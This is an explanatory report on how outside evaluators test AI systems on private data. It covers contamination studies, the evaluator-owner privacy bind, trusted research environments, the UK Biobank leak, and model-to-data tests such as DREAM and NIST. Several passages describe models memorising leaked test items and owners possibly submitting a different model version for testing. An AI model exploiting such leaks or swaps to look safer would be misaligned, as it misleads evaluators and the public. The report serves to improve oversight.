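# Independent safety evaluation of AI systems on private test data

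## Why must some test data stay private, and what does an outside evaluator need from it?

In an independent safety evaluation, a person or organisation outside the company that built an AI system tests it. The aim is usually to measure how often the system fails in a defined way, such as missing a tumour on a scan or giving dangerous advice to a user in crisis. The tester needs material such as scans, prompts, conversations or exam questions. The most informative material is often private, and the tester is not allowed to copy it, publish it or even look at it.

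A test on private data involves three parties: the evaluator, which tests the system and reports on it; the model owner, the company or group that controls the system; and the data holder, which controls the test data. One body may fill two of these roles. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 pilot in which Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore to test a Google model, so the institute was both evaluator and data holder. A model owner can also be the data holder, because it keeps the records of its users' conversations. Three separate bodies fill the roles when, for example, a university group tests a company's diagnostic model on a hospital's scans.

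### Three reasons for secrecy

Some test data must stay private because they describe people. PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data, hosts the MIMIC collections of hospital records, which researchers may use only after signing an agreement. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) says the agreement forbids sharing the records with third parties, which includes sending them to an online AI service. PhysioNet strongly recommends running a model locally instead.

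Other data lose their value once the test taker has seen them. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI that measure whether an AI system can work out unfamiliar rules. Its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, rests on the principle that "the test taker must not know what the test will be", so the foundation publishes some tasks and keeps others private.

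The third reason is that the content is hazardous or classified. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear weapons into worrying and harmless ones. The NNSA had to keep some of its information classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts.

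The reason for keeping test data private determines who must be kept out and for how long. Exam questions need protection mainly from model owners, and only until the evaluator retires the test. Patient records need protection from everyone without approval, including the evaluator, because disclosing them does harm even if no model learns from them. Weapons information stays dangerous long after the evaluation ends.

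### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of web text, which can easily include a published test and its answers. The model can then score well by reproducing memorized answers, which makes the score misleading.

A few years ago, outsiders could do little more than look for signs that a model had been trained on test data. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 31 open models on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH. The paper compared how well each model predicted the exact wording of the problems with how well it predicted paraphrases. A model that predicts the original wording much better has probably been trained on it. About half of the models showed signs of training on the benchmarks' practice problems, which is legitimate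 but makes comparisons unfair when developers don't disclose it. Evidence of leaked test problems was weaker, but one small model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly completed every sampled five-token sequence in 25 problems from the MATH test set. The method misses some cases, since a model trained on both the practice and the test problems can look just like a model trained on neither.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch and deliberately mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem MATH test into the training text. With up to 10 copies, scores stayed close to those of models trained without the test. At around 100 copies, they jumped to the maximum. The models had only memorised the test, because when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to practically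 zero, the same level as the uncontaminated models.

The largest of these models had only 344 million parameters, so the threshold of 100 copies probably doesn't apply to frontier models. Their threshold could be higher or lower, because larger models gained more from the same number of copies but also lost the advantage more readily when the researchers trained them for longer on fresh text.

Rewording a test is probably not enough to clean it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", items that pose the same task as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder set from programming contests. Developers' usual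 filters look mostly for matching strings of text, and the best single filter removed only 6.5% of the duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues then measured the effect by training models on artificial duplicates of some items from MuSR, a reasoning test, at a rate of about 4 in 10,000 training items, their estimate of how often duplicates occur naturally. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on MuSR items whose duplicates the models had *not* seen. In the team's wider experiments, related tests mostly showed no such gain. The team found no MuSR-like problems in the Olmo 3 data it searched, so the experiment shows what this kind of contamination can do but gives little evidence about MuSR's published scores. Schaeffer and colleagues probably got a different result because their models were too small to do the maths at all, while Olmo 3 could pick up the pattern of a test from examples.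 For an evaluator, the finding means that publishing half of a test can inflate scores on the half that stays secret.

Frontier models have also memorized some test items. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a popular set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from open-source projects. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task text for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

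All of this evidence comes from maths, code and reasoning puzzles, and none of the studies measured the effect on safety tests. Safety tests are probably vulnerable in the same way, because a model that has trained on the exact prompts, paired with good answers, will handle those prompts well and fail less often in the test than in use.

### Why neither side can simply hand over its part

The surest way to keep a test out of training data is never to show it to the model owner. This is easy with an open-weight model because the evaluator can download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run the test on its own machines.

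With a proprietary model, the evaluator usually works through an API, a connection that carries prompts to the model owner's servers and answers back. Encryption protects a prompt in transit, but the server must decrypt it before the model can process it. The model owner therefore receives the whole test in plain text. Many companies offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store prompts. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that it is unclear whether an evaluator could ever verify such a promise. A company could also break it unintentionally, since PhysioNet warns that a service may still log or cache data internally.

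The ARC Prize Foundation designs its test on the assumption that tasks sent to AI providers may leak. It requires zero data retention from every provider it tests, but still calls the tasks it sends them "semi-private". It releases a new version of the test roughly once a year. It also monitors the gap between scores on published and semi-private tasks, because a narrowing gap can mean that the semi-private ones have leaked. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the second version of the test has 120 semi-private tasks and 120 fully private ones that never go to commercial APIs.

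Alternatively, the model owner could hand over the weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model without limit and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues say that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that governments increasingly treat the security of weights as a national security matter. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), either the evaluator has historically had to take the risk of giving up its prompts or the model owner has had to take the risk of giving up its weights.

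### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues state this bind formally. Take a model owner M and an evaluator E.

- I_M and I_E are the sets of information that each of them has. They may overlap.
- P_M is the part of I_M that the owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and P_E is the part of I_E that the evaluator wants to hide from the owner.
- R_E is the part of I_M that the evaluator needs for the test, and R_M is the part of I_E that the owner needs.

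There is a privacy problem if the evaluator needs something that the owner wants to hide (P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅), or if the owner needs something that the evaluator wants to hide (P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅). (The paper's wording of the first condition swaps the two parties, but the symbols are clear.) If both conditions hold, there is a *mutual* privacy problem. "Information" here includes models, datasets and procedures, as well as assurances, such as proof that the model under test is the one on sale.

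The first overlap includes the model's weights, training data and design details, which are useful to an evaluator and sensitive for an owner. The second is less obvious, because the owner has no real need to read the test questions. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the owner needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and guarding whatever it has received. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator at work, which reveals the test. A method that provided the assurance without requiring the owner to watch would remove this half of the problem.

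Not everyone agrees that evaluators should hide their tests from a model's owner. After an outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an owner can give most of that help by granting better access and explaining the model, though the evaluator will have to rediscover some of what the owner already knows. This seems right for a fixed set of questions, where the owner's advice adds little, but it's less convincing for open-ended probing, which depends mostly on knowing the model's weak spots.

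The definition also covers only two actors. A hospital that acts as a separate data holder adds a third private set, which may have to stay hidden from the other two actors.

### What it takes to estimate a failure rate

The evaluator usually wants to estimate a failure rate, which is the share of cases from a stated population in which the system fails in a defined way. A trustworthy estimate needs a sample from the right population, correct labels, the right version of the system, and enough cases.

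The nuclear classifier shows how much a test result depends on the prompts used. Anthropic reports that on several hundred artificial prompts, it caught 94.8% of the worrying ones and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were worrying, whereas in real use, conversations about nuclear matters of any kind are rare. On real traffic, the classifier did raise false alarms, for instance on conversations about news from the Middle East.

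Labels are wrong more often than one might expect. A label records the right answer for a case, and the grader, a person or a model, uses it to decide whether an output counts as a failure. When OpenAI audited 138 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 often failed, it found material flaws in 59.4% of them, many of which caused the tests to reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, at a time when the best model was failing 19% of it. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some of them have tests so lax that incomplete fixes pass. Private test data are harder to check for such flaws because fewer people are allowed to see them.

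A model owner could submit one version of a model for testing and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID, which would expose a swap without revealing anything about the design. Sometimes the evaluator wants a version that differs from the one on sale. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has completed more than 40 evaluations, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) says that developers frequently supply it with models that have reduced or no safeguards. Testing such models is a sensible way to find out the worst a model can do, but it doesn't measure the failure rate of the product that the public uses.

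The number of test cases limits what even a perfect result can show. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 independent, randomly drawn cases and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.0099. So a true rate of about 1% is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, and at that rate a million conversations would include about 10,000 failures. The upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, while a clean run on a private set of 120 items only rules out rates above roughly 2.5%.

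When failures do occur, the estimated failure rate has a range around it, called a confidence interval. With 15 failures in 300 cases, the estimate is 5% and the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 8%. Comparing two systems takes more data. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests roughly 400 to 600 cases per system to detect a difference of five percentage points in pass rate. That fits systems that pass around 90% of the time, but for pass rates near 50%, the standard formula gives almost 1,600 cases per system. When the data is private, each case means getting approval for another patient record or risking the exposure of another secret question.

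When the data must stay private, an evaluator can get such an estimate in four main ways. The evaluator can work inside a trusted research environment, a controlled computing system where approved people analyse sensitive data and only checked results can leave. In model-to-data testing, the data holder receives the model, runs it and returns the scores. The model can also be run on the data inside a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Finally, the evaluator can test on a substitute, which may be synthetic data or a public stand-in, meaning a published set of real data that resembles the private one.

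## How does an evaluator work inside a trusted research environment?

In a trusted research environment, researchers analyse sensitive data where it is held, usually through a remote desktop on a computer that the environment's operator controls. They can read the records and run programs on them but can't copy them out. Hospitals and research bodies have traditionally shared such data by removing names and other identifying details, then sending copies to approved researchers to analyse on their own computers.

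### The Five Safes

Environments in the UK generally base their rules on the Five Safes, a framework that the Office for National Statistics developed for its own sensitive data. HDR UK's *Trusted Research Environments* (2020), a guide from the national institute for health data research, adapts it to health records. In outline:

- Safe people: only trained and authorised people get in. They prove who they are, disclose their funding and any conflicts of interest, and sign a binding agreement.
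- Safe projects: the data holder approves one particular use of the data, which must be in the public interest.
- Safe data: the holder removes or blurs identifying details and supplies only what the project needs.
- Safe settings: the computing system keeps outsiders out and stops insiders from copying data.
- Safe outputs: nothing leaves that could reveal facts about an individual.

HDR UK treats the Five Safes as adjustable controls. A holder that keeps researchers in a tightly restricted setting can show them more detailed records, so an evaluator working inside may see better data than one who receives a copy. The framework remains current. UK government guidance on human genomic data, issued in July 2026, focused on the Five Safes, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026).

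### From application to released result

Suppose a university group wants to know how often an open-weight language model overlooks a dangerous drug combination in GP (family doctor) records. The group first applies to the data holder, describing the project's purpose, funding, ethics approval, methods and duration, and listing the software it wants to use.

The model also needs approval. UK LLC, which runs an environment for data from long-running population studies, last revised its policy on AI models in December 2025. Applicants must name the model, link to the repository that hosts it and explain how they will use it. A team already working in the environment must apply for an amendment if adding a model would change its research question.

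The evaluator then usually completes training and paperwork. The best evidence on this step is *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (2022), an interview study with 22 operators, most of them in the UK. Of the 20 who answered the question about training, 17 require it, typically on data protection law, security and how published statistics can identify people. Most also have researchers and a senior colleague sign an agreement not to misuse the data.

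The group can then ask the operator to import its model and code. Staff usually check them by hand, and also use virus scanners and trial runs in an isolated system. Twelve of 19 operators allowed researchers to import both code and data, three allowed only code, two allowed only data, and one allowed neither. UK LLC forbids importing supplementary data with a model, including synthetic data for illustration or training. This could hinder an evaluator who wants to run a few artificial cases first to confirm that the model behaves the same inside the environment as it did outside.

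*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a large evaluation inside an environment that the company GraphNet provides for NHS Cheshire and Merseyside, a regional health body in north-west England. The researchers received approval after a data protection impact assessment and had access for five months, from June to November 2025. The dataset linked GP visits, prescriptions and hospital stays for 2,125,549 adults. Patients with any GP record had an average of 1,010 recorded events, and the researchers assembled each patient's events into a profile.

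A dataset like this lets the evaluator draw cases from a complete, well-described population instead of relying on examples someone has chosen to share, which solves one of the hardest problems in estimating a failure rate. It also shows whom the result applies to. In Cheshire and Merseyside, 26.6% of patients live in the most deprived tenth of areas in England, and only 7.7% live in the least deprived tenth. If a model fails more often on patients with many illnesses and prescriptions, its failure rate there could differ from the national one.

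After the run, the evaluator studies the errors and asks to export specific files, such as a table of failure rates by age group. Staff review the request, sometimes with the data holder. All 22 operators in the interview study release aggregate tables and graphs, subject to rules on small groups, but they generally refuse to release anything about an individual patient. An evaluator can therefore read a failure in full but can usually publish only a general description of it.

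### Why it helps to read the failures

The main advantage of working inside a trusted research environment is that the evaluator can read individual cases. When a model's answer disagrees with the label, the model may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or the record may lack the information needed to decide. An evaluator who receives only a score can't tell which. OpenAI's staff had to read the company's bug-fixing tasks to discover that many of them were flawed.

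Correcting wrong labels can change the measured failure rate substantially. If a model disagrees with the label in 50 of 1,000 cases, its apparent failure rate is 5%. If a doctor reads all 50 and finds that the label was wrong in 20 of them, the rate drops to 3%. The doctor should also read a random sample of the cases where model and label agreed, because both may have made the same mistake, and correcting only the disagreements can only make the model look better.

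Even inside the environment, the evaluator sees only the data that the data holder has put there. The records exported for the Cheshire and Merseyside study contained coded entries but no free-text notes. If a doctor had explained in a note why they deliberately prescribed a risky combination of drugs, a reviewer checking the model's warning would not have seen the explanation.

An evaluator who reads records also sees whatever the holder failed to remove. One operator in the interview study supplied a field that normally held hospital names but in some records held private addresses. The researchers saw the addresses, but the data never left the environment, and the operator replaced the field.

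### Limits for testing AI

Operators built these environments mainly for statistics on tables of data, which need little computing power. The interview study lists what they offered in 2022, from a single processor with 8 GB of memory to a host with about 2,000 processor cores. Only one entry is a cluster of GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models. At the upper end, a typical virtual machine had 32 to 64 GB of memory. A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 140 GB for the parameters alone. Some environments have surely improved since then, and those in a public cloud can rent more computing power if the project can pay for it.

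The lack of an internet connection is a harder limit on testing commercial models. Operators block internet access so that data can't leak out, which also cuts off every model that its owner serves only through an API. Opening a connection to the API would mean sending patient records to the model owner's servers, which the environment exists to prevent. The strongest proprietary models are therefore out of reach unless the owner agrees to install a copy inside. An owner might be more willing to do that than to give the evaluator a copy, since the barriers that keep patient data in would also keep the weights in. But the owner would have to trust the operator's staff, who control the machines.

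Each stage adds delay. Staff may have to recheck imports by hand after each small change to the code, and some operators limit the number of exports or charge more for frequent ones. One allowed student projects only two exports in total. None of the 22 operators thought software could replace human checkers. Delays matter more for an AI test than for, say, a study of heart disease, because the model's owner may have replaced the tested version by the time the results come out.

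Operators also have rules on taking models out, because a model trained on private records can memorise some of them. An outsider with a copy of the model may be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, a technique known as membership inference. A dishonest researcher could also hide records among the weights, where a human checker would have almost no chance of finding them. In 2022, five of the 22 operators allowed researchers to export models, eight prohibited it and five were willing to consider it. UK LLC still prohibits it under all circumstances.

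This last rule has little effect on most evaluators, who bring in a finished model and need to take out only a set of scores. It does matter if they train something on the private data, such as a grader that learns from doctors' judgements, because they can't reuse it elsewhere. It also matters when the model under test was itself trained inside the environment, because outside evaluators can't get a copy.

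Dementias Platform UK, which runs an environment for dementia research, has looked for ways around the problem. In *Perspectives & Recommendations on the Development of Safe AI*, Hotchkiss, Squires and colleagues write that researchers want to export a model to publish it, to train it further on other data, or to use it in clinics, and argue that none of these strictly requires the model to leave. Other researchers can apply to use it inside the environment, the operator can connect the environment securely to other datasets, and clinics can send queries to a copy that the environment hosts. If a model does have to leave, they recommend that the researcher build in privacy protections and that the operator test them before release. The data owners they consulted felt that simulated attacks on a model would give them enough assurance to release it.

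By 2025 the platform had put this into practice. *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment* (Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson, 2025) reports that the platform now has a procedure for assessing each model's risks, secure hosting, and links to other datasets for external validation. The paper does not give the number of models assessed. Hosting seems the most useful part for evaluators, because it could let an outsider test a model trained on private records while the model stays inside the environment.

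### The UK Biobank incident

UK Biobank, a study that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, shows what happens when an environment lacks one of the five controls, in this case output checking. Until 2024, approved researchers could download most of its data with names and other identifiers removed. From mid-2024, with a few exceptions, they had to work on a cloud platform, where policy and technical controls restricted downloads of participants' records. They could still download their own results, but nobody checked whether those files contained records. *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (March 2026), by the privacy campaign group medConfidential, stated that UK Biobank claimed to run a trusted research environment, "seemingly without output checking", and that nobody had independently assessed whether it met the Five Safes.

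On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank's staff examined more than 160 listings, according to its oversight committee's report (UK Biobank, 2026). Most offered consultancy or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records. One of these advertised tables covering all 500,000 volunteers, including coded diagnoses. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that no one bought data through them.

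All three cases were traced to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In one, according to the lead researcher, a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login. In another, a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases the people involved altered the data before exporting it from the platform. The committee stresses that its account relies heavily on what the institutions told it, which it had little opportunity to verify.

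UK Biobank had vetted its researchers and their projects, but at least two of the exporters had never been vetted. Vetting people protects data only while no one else uses their logins. Checking outgoing files works regardless of who is logged in, and an environment that allows unchecked downloads is in effect still sending out copies. The operators' study had recommended in 2022 that environments prepare for this combination of stolen credentials and deliberately hidden data.

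UK Biobank says that once it has a system for checking outputs, such an incident "should no longer be possible". That is probably right for bulk exports of tables, but too optimistic for smaller leaks. In the 2022 study, operators said that researchers can photograph or capture their screens, which is hard to detect, and that human checkers make mistakes. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes more broadly that data holders should keep overseeing how researchers use data after granting access, including in new schemes such as the European Health Data Space. New checks also don't affect copies that researchers downloaded before 2024. UK Biobank now plans to have researchers delete those from finished projects, and to audit whether they have.

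The response shows how much an evaluator depends on the operator. UK Biobank shut the platform to everyone, including researchers whose analyses were still running. In *A message to our participants*, the chief executive, Collins, initially planned to reopen it with a strict limit on file sizes and daily monitoring of exports. The conditions became stricter after the committee's review. In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) told researchers to expect a phased return from September, with no downloads at first, then manual checks with limited capacity, and automated checks by early 2027. He extended all projects by six months.

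UK Biobank's platform had not reopened by the end of September. The Chinese news outlet Caixin reported on 13 November, in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), that an independent security firm had cleared the platform and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and national health data bodies. An evaluator who was halfway through a test in April would have lost more than six months through no fault of their own.

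### Sending in code instead of a person

Some data holders run the evaluator's program on the real data themselves and return only the results, so the evaluator never enters the environment. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on patient records, works roughly this way. Researchers develop their code on dummy data and submit it to run remotely.

The nonprofit OpenMined has built free software called PySyft that lets other organisations do the same. A query goes through four steps:

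1. The data holder provides mock data, which have the same structure as the real data but invented values.
2. The evaluator writes the analysis and tests it on the mock data.
3. The holder reads the code and either approves it or asks for changes.
4. The holder runs the approved code on the real data, inspects the result and releases it.

OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a trial with EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group. EleutherAI hosted a non-public set of over 200,000 training documents, and an outside evaluator tried to find out whether it contained knowledge about three biological agents: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and the respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The team chose these relatively harmless agents as stand-ins for dangerous pathogens. The UK's AI Safety Institute had supplied some of the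 documents, which contained a lot of material on the three agents.

The evaluator used a standard keyword search that ranks a document higher if the search term appears often in that document and in few others. Precision and recall describe how well the search worked. Precision is the share of the returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant documents that the search returned.

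| Search term | Precision | Recall | Share of all documents that the search returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01% |
| influenza | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.03% |
| RSV | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.03% |

The search worked fairly well for the bacterium, whose name has few variants. For RSV, about nine in ten hits were false alarms (a precision of 0.11), and the search still missed four in ten relevant documents. OpenMined notes that the goal was only a yes-or-no answer and that better search methods exist. But with so many false alarms, a few hits are weak evidence for a "yes" unless someone reads them. In the trial, EleutherAI read the roughly 60 flagged documents and gave the evaluator a summary. In a real audit, the same arrangement would leave the judgement to the organisation under scrutiny. OpenMined suggests that the holder could release a small sample of documents so that the evaluator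 can see what went wrong.

The team could calculate precision and recall only because it knew which documents were relevant. An evaluator who queries a company's real training data does not know this. OpenMined therefore concludes that evaluators must measure how well their method works on data they can see before they send it in.

The arrangement also protects only the holder's secrets. The holder reads the evaluator's code, so it learns what the evaluator is looking for. An evaluator checking whether a secret test had leaked into a model's training data would have to reveal the test questions in the search or find a way to disguise them.

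OpenMined has also tried the approach on real companies' data, in a project described in the GOV.UK case study *OpenMined*. The project followed the 2019 terrorist attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, by a man radicalised partly by online content. Governments and technology companies wanted outsiders to be able to study how recommendation algorithms spread such material. By November 2023, OpenMined had installed PySyft at the video site DailyMotion and at LinkedIn, and four outside researchers had queried logs of how users interacted with the recommendations. PySyft automatically enforced each company's limit on how much the answers could reveal about individual users.

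The project's success with four researchers and two companies is limited evidence for the case study's conclusion that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. The first researcher produced descriptive statistics for the others to build on, which is far less than finding and explaining a model's failures. PySyft also wasn't yet ready for trials on private data without OpenMined's help, according to the case study itself.

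Remote queries suit questions that the evaluator can define fully in advance, such as how often a system recommended a certain kind of video. They work less well when the evaluator needs to follow up on a surprising result, since each new question needs separate approval. The evaluator also has to trust that the holder ran the approved code, unchanged, on the data it had promised. OpenMined lists a way to verify this among the features that PySyft still needs.

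## How can a model be sent to the data and tested there?

Model-to-data testing also lets the evaluator design the test and report the result without seeing any private records, but here the model runs where the data is held and only the scores leave.

### Testing with one data holder

Some of the best-documented examples come from the DREAM Challenges, a series of open competitions in biomedical data analysis. Ellrott, Buchanan and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducible biomedical benchmarking in the cloud*, review five competitions in which the final test data stayed hidden from the entrants. In outline, such a test works like this:

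1. The organiser describes the format of the hidden data and of the answers it expects, and provides a small sample for practice.
2. The model owner puts the model in a container, a package that holds a program together with all the other software it needs, so that it should run the same way on any computer.
3. The organiser runs the container on a small dataset to catch crashes before paying for a long run.
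4. The container runs on the hidden data, behind a firewall, and writes out a prediction for each case.
5. A scoring program compares the predictions with the correct answers, and the organiser sends back the score.

Crashes are hard to fix because the model owner can't see what went wrong. Programmers normally read the log, a file in which the program records what it is doing, but a program can also write private data into its log. The organisers of two of the competitions strictly limited the size of logs. Ellrott and colleagues recommend returning logs only from runs on simulated or public data.

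The organiser also has to pay for the computing. One competition on tumour genetics capped the cost of each method at $7 per tumour, which bought about 12 hours on a high-memory machine. Some other competitions set time limits to exclude methods that ran for days.

Because the organiser has a working copy of every model, they can correct mistakes in the test data and rerun all the models. In an ordinary competition, entrants download the test cases and upload their answers, so a mistake in the data means asking everyone to start again. The organisers of the tumour competition reran the models when they improved their simulated tumours. An organiser can also run the same models on data from another hospital, which turned out to be important for mammography.

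### The Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge

In this competition, which ran from 2016 to 2017, entrants built models to read screening mammograms, which are breast X-rays used to look for early cancer. Each model estimated how likely a woman was to be diagnosed with breast cancer within 12 months. According to Ellrott and colleagues, 57 teams submitted 310 models. In *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*, Schaffter, Buist and colleagues (2020) count 126 participating teams, 31 of which entered the final round. The count of 126 presumably includes teams that signed up but never submitted a model.

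Kaiser Permanente Washington, a US healthcare provider, supplied 144,231 examinations of 85,580 women. The organisers used half for training, 20% for a public leaderboard and 30% for the final test. Training also took place behind the firewall. The organisers scored at most nine leaderboard submissions per team, so that teams couldn't keep adjusting their models to fit the leaderboard data. The Karolinska Institute in Sweden supplied another 166,578 examinations, which the organisers used only for testing.

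The main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with cancer than to one without. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The median AUC in the final round was 0.611, and the best was 0.858. The organisers then built an "ensemble", which weighs and combines the scores of models from the leading teams. Its AUC was 0.895 on the American data and 0.923 on the Swedish data.

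Both groups of women were mostly white. *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation* (Hsu, Hippe and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the ensemble would work as well elsewhere, using 37,317 examinations from UCLA, a university health system in Los Angeles. The researchers could run the ensemble because the competition's rules required the winning software to be freely available. Cancers are rare, so they included a larger share of them and then weighted the results to match the full set of 121,753 examinations. The AUC fell to 0.85.

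An AUC is not a failure rate. To get one, the researchers had to choose a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. They chose it so that the model caught the same share of cancers as the radiologists, the doctors who had originally read the scans. They could then compare how often each raised a false alarm in women without cancer:

| Data | Share of cancers caught | False alarms: best single model | False alarms: ensemble | False alarms: radiologist | False alarms: ensemble plus radiologist |
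|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington State | 85.9% | 33.7% | 23.9% | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| Sweden | 77.1% | 12.0% | 7.5% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| Los Angeles | 82.6% | 34.9% | 30.3% | 7.0% | 7.5% |

No model on its own came close to the radiologists. When the ensemble also took a radiologist's opinion into account, it reduced false alarms in the first two places but not in Los Angeles. In Sweden, this advantage disappeared when the comparison was with the joint decision of two radiologists, which is the usual practice there.

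The difference is even larger if the threshold is set to match the radiologists' false alarms instead. In Los Angeles, the ensemble then missed 45% of cancers and the radiologists missed 17%.

Hsu and colleagues also found that, among women who had already had breast cancer, the system combining the ensemble with the radiologist's opinion caught 60% of cancers, while the radiologist alone caught 85%. The combined system must therefore have overruled some correct readings. Hsu and colleagues point out that scars from earlier surgery can look like cancer, and that most of the models had been trained on public datasets that usually leave out women with a history of the disease. Among Hispanic women, the combined system raised false alarms in 10.6% of healthy cases, compared with 7.4% for the radiologist. Both the combined system and the radiologist missed more cancers in women with dense breasts,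 where tumours are harder to see.

The result for women with earlier cancer is striking, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 72% because few of them had a new cancer. This problem affects the whole field. Only 283 of the 25,657 women in the final American test had cancer, so the estimate that the model catches 85.9% of cancers is uncertain by about four percentage points either way. The precision of an estimate of caught or missed cancers depends far more on the number of cancers in the test than on the number of women.

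The table probably also overstates the models' performance. Both studies chose each threshold using the same cases they used to measure false alarms. A clinic has to choose its threshold in advance, and a threshold that works in Washington might catch a different share of cancers in Los Angeles.

### NIST's face recognition tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, has tested face recognition on hidden data for many years. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) described a continuous test, with new results whenever developers submitted algorithms. The test is still running under a new name. By March 2026, it included more than 350 algorithms that check whether two photos show the same person, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

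Developers of face recognition algorithms send NIST a software library in a fixed format, and NIST runs it on photos that the developers can't access. In a separate test, algorithms search for a face in a large collection. NIST reported in 2019 that the main dataset for this test had 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) prohibits anonymous entries, so companies can't use a code name to avoid being linked to poor results.

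Such large collections let evaluators measure very rare failures. A false match happens when an algorithm decides that photos of two different people show the same person. NIST's default setting for some comparisons allows one false match in a million. By the rule of thumb from the first section, an evaluator would need about three million independent comparisons without a false match to show that the true rate is that low, far more than most hospitals or companies could supply.

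The algorithm can also fail to recognise someone. At the one-in-a-million setting, a new entry from the company Iris ID failed to match 1.08% of pairs of border photos showing the same person, which placed it 112th.

An overall rate can hide large differences between groups. NIST studied nearly 200 algorithms in 2019 and found that most varied in accuracy between demographic groups, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations*. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now lists each algorithm's best and worst false match rate across 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. It sets the threshold so that the overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000, then shows how far each group's rate differs from that figure.

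The two kinds of mistake tend to have different causes. False match rates differ between groups even when the photos are excellent, for instance because the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from one group. Failures to recognise someone depend heavily on the photo. Poor lighting for dark-skinned travellers, or a camera at the wrong height for very tall ones, can raise the failure rate for the whole group. A test on one data holder's photos therefore measures the algorithm together with that holder's cameras and staff, and the result may not apply where the equipment is better or worse.

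### Federated evaluation with MedPerf

A single hospital can't show how a model performs elsewhere, as the Los Angeles results illustrate. Federated evaluation sends the same model to several data holders and combines their scores. MedPerf, a free platform from the nonprofit MLCommons, organises this for medical AI. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, describe four roles:

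- The benchmark committee, which may consist of doctors, regulators or patient groups, designs the test and is the evaluator in this report's terms.
- The data holders, such as hospitals, prepare and label their own data and run the models.
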